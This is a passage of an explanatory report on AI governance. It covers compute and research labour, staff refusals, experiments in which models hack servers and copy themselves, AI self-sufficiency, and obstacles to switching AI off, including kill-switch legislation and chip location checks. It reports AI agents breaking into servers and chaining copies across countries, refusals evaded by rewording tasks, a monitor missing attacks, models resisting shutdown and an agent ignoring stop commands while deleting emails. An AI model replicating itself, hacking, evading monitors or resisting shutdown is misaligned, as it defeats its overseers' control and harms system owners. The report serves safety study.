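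The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are good enough. Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that AI researchers could get round a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making each one more efficient. Davidson also doubted that figures from ordinary conditions would hold when labour became a thousand times more plentiful. However, some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, and a developer may discover this only by paying for a large run. Whitfill later wrote with Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, that the debate needs experiments. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

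METR's figures don't settle the matter either. Suppose that AI labour alone raised Anthropic's pace 1.8 times, which is 80 percent of the way to a doubling, and ignore any growth in compute. Total research labour must then have risen ninefold at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2-fold at 1 and about 2.8-fold at 2. All three are conceivable. Another doubling of labour would distinguish them, because it would raise the pace by 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 percent at 1 and 59 percent at 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against an elasticity of 0.5, but a ceiling may not be visible until a company is close to it.

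AI labour also runs on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute increasingly means more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so the American compute advantage over China, which Parrack puts at 9 to 1, will become an advantage in research labour. A cap on research compute would likewise limit AI labour as well as experiments. If Larsen and Dean's example company cut its research compute from 64 to 15 percent and kept all its human researchers, output under the formula would be 38 percent of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5, or 55 percent with an elasticity of 2. If AI did all the research on those same chips, labour would fall along with compute, and output would drop to 23 percent whatever the elasticity.

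More efficient models would make up for some of this by doing more work per chip. Even so, replacing people with AI should make research depend more on compute and less on people.

### When staff refuse

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. *The New York Times* reported in April that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

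The Defense Department found other suppliers. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir, a data analysis company, had taken over Google's work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The protest kept Google out of the project and probably made other companies think about their own staff, but there is little sign that it delayed the technology for long.

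A threat to leave is far more powerful when nearly everyone makes it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The board gave in within days. Had they left, it would have kept the model weights and chip contracts but hardly anyone who knew how to use them. However, the employees wanted the company to carry on as before, and nobody has organised a walkout on that scale to slow AI down.

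In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest recent appeal from staff, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't threaten to stop working. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Maven case supports them, because an employee who leaves gives up any influence inside the company, and the work goes to a colleague or a competitor.

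AI could weaken such refusals further. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so losing a programmer hurts them less than it used to. For now, this may give more power to the people who choose experiments and judge the results. If AI can't yet do this work well, their judgement is scarce, and a few dozen of them leaving together could hurt a company more than a strike by hundreds of programmers. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff may therefore slow its capability research more than the six-week delay does, especially if the group includes senior researchers.

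That power would last only until AI can also choose and judge experiments, the first of the two milestones in Lifland's forecast. After that, employees who object could no longer stop the research by leaving, but they could still warn regulators and the public, as long as the company employs enough people for someone to notice what it is doing.

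## Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves

Staff who leave and suppliers who cut off service can stop an AI system only while it runs on machines they operate or supply. Their refusal would matter much less if the system could get other servers and copy itself onto them. It could rent servers, which takes money and an account, or break into someone else's. Researchers have tested these steps by telling models to carry them out, so the results show what models can do but not whether a model would try it unprompted.

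### The separate skills

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining the weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running outside human control. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 20 families of tasks for it, such as opening a cloud account or copying weights past security measures.

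The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

A score above 50 percent therefore requires a p of only about 7 percent, so a model could pass that mark and still fail about fourteen times out of fifteen. That success rate is good enough for an agent that can retry freely, but not for one whose failures alert a security team.

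The models were better at obtaining compute than at keeping copies running. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, order a machine of the right size and pay in cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up copies that would last, and they never passed a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching document. So in 2025, a cloud company or bank could keep an AI agent out just by checking identities, unless a person helped the agent. AISI expected better image generators to weaken that barrier soon.

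### A machine handed over

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole copying process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each of 32 models to replicate itself on a second machine and gave it the login details, so it did not have to break in. The two "machines" were separate compartments of one server with eight Nvidia A800 chips. Each model had to work out which files it consisted of and install missing software, some of which the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. An attempt succeeded only if the copy ran independently of the original and answered a message.

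Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. The best model succeeded seven times, and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models of their own and reported that these could do only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests understated the models' abilities, perhaps because of the software around the models. Failing one such test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't replicate.

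The team mainly chose open-weight models. If an agent built on a closed model copied its software to another machine, the developer could still stop the original and the copy together.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added the break-in. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave each agent the address of a web server with a deliberately planted weakness that exposed login details. The agent had to find the weakness without being told what it was, take control of the server, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

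| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 58% | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent came from better system administration, although news reports presented it as progress in hacking. Opus 4 already broke into the server every time, but it usually failed afterwards, when it had to transfer the weights and get the model running. The targets were too easy to show how much better the newer models had become at breaking in.

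Leaving out refusals raises some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 percent of all attempts. Still, Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that describing the task differently could get around a refusal. Refusals therefore offer little protection against a determined person.

The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. The agent broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The test shows that such a chain is possible, not that it is likely. If each step succeeds a third of the time and nobody retries, about one chain in 27 gets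 through three steps.

### What the copies depended on

Every server in the Palisade tests already had data-centre chips, either A100s or H100s. The agents did not have to buy chips, but they still needed servers that had them, because a model runs at a useful speed only where its weights fit in memory. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They think finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

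The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the agents couldn't reach their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. The 81 percent is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed a different and weaker model. If Anthropic had closed the account, Opus would have stopped, but the Qwen copies would have kept running. To replicate itself, a closed model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's data centre, and in *RepliBench* models succeeded in stealing weights only when security was simple.

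A finished copy of Qwen, like any downloaded open-weight model, needed nothing from its developer to run. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from one machine to the other. Hugging Face could in principle refuse the download, but an agent that already has the weights can copy those instead.

The network is not much of a limit either. The time to move the weights is

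seconds = gigabytes × 8 / speed in gigabits per second.

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits each. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, it takes

54 × 8 / 1 = 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

At 1 gigabit per second, copying the weights at each step of the four-country chain would have taken about 7 minutes, an eighth of the 54 minutes that a step took on average. A 500 GB model, which is a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, would take 67 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the two transfers would take 72 minutes and 11 hours, so a slow connection delays replication but doesn't prevent it.

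### Spreading without data-centre chips

Two later experiments tried to avoid needing a data-centre chip in every target. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. It used machines it had taken over to run an open-weight model that planned the next attacks. The test network included Windows and Linux computers and small internet-connected devices. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can refuse service.

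In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one simulated attack on a company network would take about eight years.

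They also tested spreading on eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese report on the study, adds that the model GLM-5.2 installed on them had only 8 billion parameters so, as with Opus and Qwen, a large model had set up a small one. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence, so copies that small would probably not have spread far on their own. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

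Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the worm and that the target machines required no login. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The researchers had conceded much of this, calling their results an upper bound and writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

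A replicator running on home devices would be hard to remove but also weak. The Kimwolf network had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. The researchers calculated, according to Wallstreetcn, that a network of that size could do the work of about 40 H100s, which is around 5 percent of the 750 that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. A network that large would also take time to build. Nolan reports an expected doubling time of a few days, and going from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about two months at three days each.

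### Planted weaknesses and visible traffic

Security specialists mostly accept Palisade's results but dispute how well they apply to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thinks even moderate monitoring in a company could make the outcome far less frightening. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defensive layers, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them.

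Critics also doubt that the network traffic from copying a model could go unnoticed. The copied Qwen model was about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, whereas an ordinary worm may be smaller than a photograph. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too many resources. He worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

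Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy, but reply that the same kinds of weakness regularly appear in real software. On traffic, they argue that large transfers of model weights are routine wherever people work on AI. Servers with suitable chips are mostly in those places, which strengthens the argument. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder.

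The 10-day figure is less convincing because it covers intruders of all kinds, many of whom try to avoid notice. A running model, however, keeps expensive chips busy. Somebody is usually paying for those chips and waiting to use them, and may well notice within hours that they have slowed down.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's broader reply that today's barriers won't last because AI is getting better at hacking so quickly. Palisade accepts that AI will also help defenders and that nobody knows which side will gain more. AI models can already break into real systems. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests, which Anthropic blamed on a containment failure.

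### Money, time and opposition

None of these experiments required an agent to pay for its servers over a long period. Palisade puts the rent for one A100, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. An agent that rented servers instead of stealing them would have to earn that much every month for each copy, and pass identity checks to receive and spend the money. In *RepliBench*, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but this falls far short of earning a steady income.

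No one has shown that copies can survive for months. Palisade ended its chain after three steps, with the last copy still working. Over a longer period, a machine's owner may update its software, change its passwords or wipe it. Stolen servers also need people to maintain them.

Growth against opposition is the hardest part to test safely. Palisade built a simulator in which every copy keeps attacking and never runs out of targets, and Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is about what one gets if each copy tries a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 percent of the time:

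1.81^16 ≈ 13,000.

The figure is too high even as an upper limit, which is how Palisade describes it, because it assumes each copy is as capable as Opus. The copies in the experiment were Qwen models. The same calculation gives about 100 with the 33 percent success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the models that copied themselves.

Outside a simulator, defenders also remove copies. The number of copies keeps growing only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down:

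new copies per copy = success rate per attempt × attempts before shutdown.

At one attempt an hour and a success rate of a third, a copy has to last three hours to replace itself. If it lasts 10 days, it can make 240 attempts and needs only one to succeed. If someone removes it after a day, it needs one success in 24 attempts. Much of the disagreement between Palisade and its critics is about the success rate and how long a copy lasts. Nobody has measured either for an AI agent that has to find its own targets among real, defended servers. A useful next test would have an agent search a large network where few machines have AI chips and a security team is trying to stop it.

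### A smaller place in safety frameworks

Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in the documents that set out which safeguards a new model needs, while models were getting better at it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required a stricter level of safeguards, called ASL-3, for models with this ability. The 2024 version made the ability a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked risks to a research category, so the ability no longer delays a release.

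Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that the risk of self-replication depends on whether a model would try to copy itself, as well as on how often it succeeds. The evidence on whether models would try is mixed. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the success rates it measured rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But when Zhang and colleagues gave models realistic jobs on a group of linked servers and put them under operational pressure, such as the threat of being shut down, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

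The case for restoring it is strongest for the developers' own closed models, which can't copy themselves until their weights get out. A rule that tied release to replication ability could require developers to protect the weights better before a model is capable enough to steal them. The rule wouldn't affect Qwen, which did copy itself and which neither company's framework covers.

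## Whether AI could run without people, and whether people could switch it off

The copies in these experiments ran on servers that people power, cool and repair. An AI system that broke into a thousand machines would still depend on that work. Many people find this reassuring, because an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working, and because people could presumably switch off a dangerous AI before then. The evidence that AI depends on people today is strong, but it is much less clear that this dependence gives people control.

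### If everyone disappeared

If everyone vanished tonight and left the machines running, electricity would probably fail first. Software balances supply and demand on a grid from second to second, but people bring fuel to power stations, restart them after faults and repair broken lines. As some stations stopped, the others would overload, and most grids would probably go down within hours or days. A large data centre typically has batteries for a few minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. A site with its own power plant might last longer. Dozens of gas turbines supply xAI's Colossus site, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, but gas arrives by pipeline, and the pressure would drop once the pumping stations stopped.

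Cooling would fail along with the power, or sooner. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a rack of 72 Blackwell chips gives off as much heat as 70 or 80 portable heaters. Pumps carry the heat away, and many sites also evaporate water from the public supply, which has its own staff. Without cooling, chips slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes.

A few data centres, perhaps those beside hydroelectric dams, might keep their power and water for longer, but repairs would then become the problem. Fans, pumps and cables break constantly in a building with tens of thousands of chips, and technicians replace the broken parts by hand. Once the spare parts ran out, somebody would have to make more, in factories that need parts of their own.

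The chips would wear out last. AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-term questions about AI, puts the working life of a GPU at 5 to 7 years. Making new chips would take the whole supply chain, from ASML's lithography machines to TSMC's packaging lines, and much knowledge that engineers have never written down.

### Why killing everyone would be self-defeating today

AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed all humans today would doom itself. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who likened defeat by a powerful AI to a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts answers that humanity could lose in that way without the AI winning.

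An AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, so the argument is a reason to think extinction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

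A commenter objected that the argument overstates the difficulties because it ignores obvious ways to reduce them. Chips last only 5 to 7 years, for example, but an AI that ran a tenth of the world's AI chips at a time and stored the rest could keep going for 50 to 70, if stored chips last and robots could swap them. That would give it decades to learn chipmaking. It couldn't put off its need for electricity and repairs in the same way, so those needs are the stronger part of the argument.

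### Self-sufficient AI

The AI Impacts argument stops working once AI can do all of this without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed that point as a milestone for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with the infrastructure they run on, that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely if every human died. Robots would have to run the power stations, mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips, and build more data centres and robots. They would also have to deal with unforeseen breakdowns.

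In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might be able to run without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long written about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

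Other dates are less useful. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to be self-sufficient, such as self-repair and a supply of spare parts, and uses chatbots' ratings of how difficult each would be. The ratings suggest that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, though human help would shorten that considerably. Chatbots in 2024 had no special insight into this, so the list is more useful than the date. At the other extreme, in one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that an updated forecast moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no new date for extinction.

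Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't useful yet because their software isn't good enough, but that AI software is improving fast. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have a dense sense of touch that no robot matches, and a human body works for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee points out that even Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, still aren't everywhere, though they worked well on a university campus six years before the debate.

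Manufacturing may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If factories made 10,000 good humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total after n years would be

robots = 10,000 × (2^n − 1).

That gives about 10 million robots after 10 years and 160 million after 14. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which fits this calculation. Cotra thinks millions might be enough, which would allow an earlier date. But doubling can't begin until somebody has a robot worth mass-producing, and robots that break down every week would spend much of their time repairing each other.

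Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily AI could acquire the knowledge of chip engineers. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular engineers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating chip factories is profitable, and that future AI may learn quickly by trial and error. This reply is more convincing for chip factories than for the production of the thousands of dull components they use, which is less profitable to automate.

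Cotra also thinks AI might not need humanoid robots, because a superintelligent system could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks the machines could take decades to develop.

### How many people AI needs

An AI would need full self-sufficiency to keep running after human extinction, but much less to gain power. Cotra therefore proposes tracking how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems. She guesses that today's population needs tens of millions, including miners, power workers and lorry drivers as well as chip engineers.

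Cotra imagines that those people could be unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI directing them step by step. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely, but hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether a few thousand people could be enough. Lee says they could not, because the last 1 percent of the work is spread around the world, and someone needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile.

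Nobody has properly counted the people in the supply chain. An annual count would show whether Cotra's or Lee's forecast is closer to the truth long before the dates they predict. A fall from tens of millions to one million would be a serious warning, even if full self-sufficiency were still decades away. Cotra points out that once the number reaches thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it.

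### Why dependence may not give control

Yamakawa sees people's physical skills as a source of bargaining power, and suggests that humanity might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep that power. But people have bargaining power only if they can act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get their chief executive reinstated.

To stop an AI by refusing to work for it, people need

refusals = people able to do the job − people the job requires + 1.

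If a data centre needs 50 technicians and 5,000 people nearby could do the work, 4,951 of them have to refuse to stop it running. If only 60 engineers in the world can service a certain machine and the AI needs 50 of them, 11 refusals are enough. Specialists who are hard to replace therefore have the most leverage, but their refusal would take effect slowly. If every lithography engineer walked out, existing chips would keep working for years. Electricity workers could stop a data centre within days, but they are much easier to replace.

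The people an AI needs might not know they were helping it. A technician who replaces a broken fan follows a work order, and can't easily tell whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Others might help for money, or because they thought the AI deserved their loyalty. AI Impacts considers this objection and answers that winning over all the relevant people around the world would be very hard. That is true of an AI that needs active allies, but most of these people already do the work for wages, and an AI that left them alone would only need them to keep working.

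People who want to switch an AI off have the harder task because they must agree that it is dangerous, that switching it off is worth what would be lost, and who should do it. Even governments disagree. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch, and quoted the objection that American superintelligences would still overrun a country that acted alone.

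### What makes an AI system hard to switch off

Speed is one obstacle to switching AI off. Fortune (2026) described how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated commands to stop. She had to shut it down, which worked because she was watching and the agent was hers.

People can't switch off a system if they don't notice that anything is wrong. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cites the three break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests, which the company found only when it reviewed the tests after an incident at OpenAI. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had tried 40 specially designed simulated attacks on its monitoring, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of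 the 40 every time.

A system can also be robust, meaning that it survives the loss of any one part. Engineers build large services this way so that customers don't notice when a server breaks. The same precautions protect a data centre from a power cut, whether accidental or deliberate. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An AI that expands by copying itself, as Qwen did across four countries in Palisade's experiment, is harder still to stop, because people would have to shut down every copy.

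A system might defend itself by hacking the people trying to stop it, threatening them or winning public sympathy. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies on many devices and restart when people became less vigilant.

The most likely obstacle to switching AI off in the near future is people's dependence on it. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations and read scans, switching it off harms patients at once, while the danger from leaving it on may be uncertain. Gruetzemacher warns that people could lose the skills to manage without AI or become unable to agree to shut it off. Emotional attachment can also make people resist a shutdown. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored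 it for paying customers within days. Nobody needed GPT-4o to survive, and far more people would oppose switching off an AI that ran a country's payments or power grid.

### Companies, courts and the power switch

Developers can easily switch off a closed model, but they have little reason to. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that companies don't like to turn off a source of revenue. When models planned to steal their own weights in tests, the companies found reasons to dismiss each case and kept the models online. Some of those reasons were good, since the tests were artificial, but a company that loses customers to competitors whenever it pauses will tend to find such reasons convincing. Michael Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, considers a local cutoff technically trivial,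 but he told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch".

A government can change those incentives. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 worked quickly because the company had the weights and obeyed.

Without that cooperation, the government would find it much harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined what American authorities could do about an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They describe six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic:

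| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Voluntarily cutting network access and passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the site | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
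| Forcing a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection may be enough |
| Cutting power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers in another country |

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented servers. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. The officials would probably need a court order first. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the power went off. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup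 power after losing their grid connection.

Members of Congress have proposed a partial remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members arrive in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In September, a similar Senate bill was reported to be coming, but the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who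 decides to stop an AI, but not how anyone would carry out the decision.

Shutting down an AI is easier when people don't have to agree on it first. Scribner reports that OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the agent unless they can tell within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause instead of a delay. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents, modelled on the automatic halts in stock markets. These suit failures in which nobody is resisting, but a resisting AI that understood the rule would try not to set off the alarm.

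### What a determined state could do

A government could take away anything that would fail if people disappeared. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, add that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of physics and computation; for example, it can't run on a chip without electricity.

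Large data centres are also easy to find, and a state could send soldiers to those on its own territory to close the gas valves and stop fuel deliveries. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard legal delays in an extreme emergency. They worry about a moderately dangerous system that never looks alarming enough for officials to do so. Leaders would also have to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of the main things they needed to establish was who was responsible.

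Closing the large sites would not remove every copy. If a worldwide shutdown missed 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the remaining 200,000 could run about 12,500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 16 chips each. The chips would be too scattered to train a successor easily, but the copies could continue hacking. Vermeer examined three ways the United States might act alone against an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, sending specialised AI to hunt it, or setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also cripple much of the infrastructure people need to survive.

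A state's ability to switch off AI therefore depends partly on how well its people can live without electricity and networks for a while. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it, and recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and emergency power. If hospitals can work on paper for a week, for example, the government can cut the network for that long without stopping their work.

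## Controls built into chips, and proposals for a global pause

A government needs the owner's cooperation, a court order or soldiers to switch off AI on machines it doesn't own. Export controls have a similar weakness, since the seller loses control of a chip on delivery. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the chip itself, so that the chip would report its location, count its operations, or stop working unless someone renewed its licence. Supporters of a worldwide pause in AI development want the same features, because rival governments won't keep to a treaty they can't check.

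*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those ready today mostly rely on people and paperwork, such as inspections, cloud companies' billing records and export licences. The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are still at the research stage.

### Location from the speed of light

A location check needs a secret key stored in the chip and trusted computers, called landmarks, at known places. It has three steps:

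1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number, which means combining it with the secret key in a calculation that nobody without the key can do, and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

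Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait, and the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

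Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, which can make a chip look further away than it is but never nearer. The method is therefore more likely to produce a false alarm than a false clearance. It is also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited by Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

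Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new science, and cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the software version on H100s.

A smuggler can't cheat by relaying the signal through a computer near the landmark, because the relay adds time. The smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the landmark, or tamper with the firmware (the chip's built-in software) that signs the reply. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The authorities would know something was wrong when no reply came, but the chip would keep working.

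### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as an optional service for data centre operators to monitor temperature, power use and faults. A program that the customer installs on each server sends readings to Nvidia but can't change how the chips work. Nvidia added that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches.

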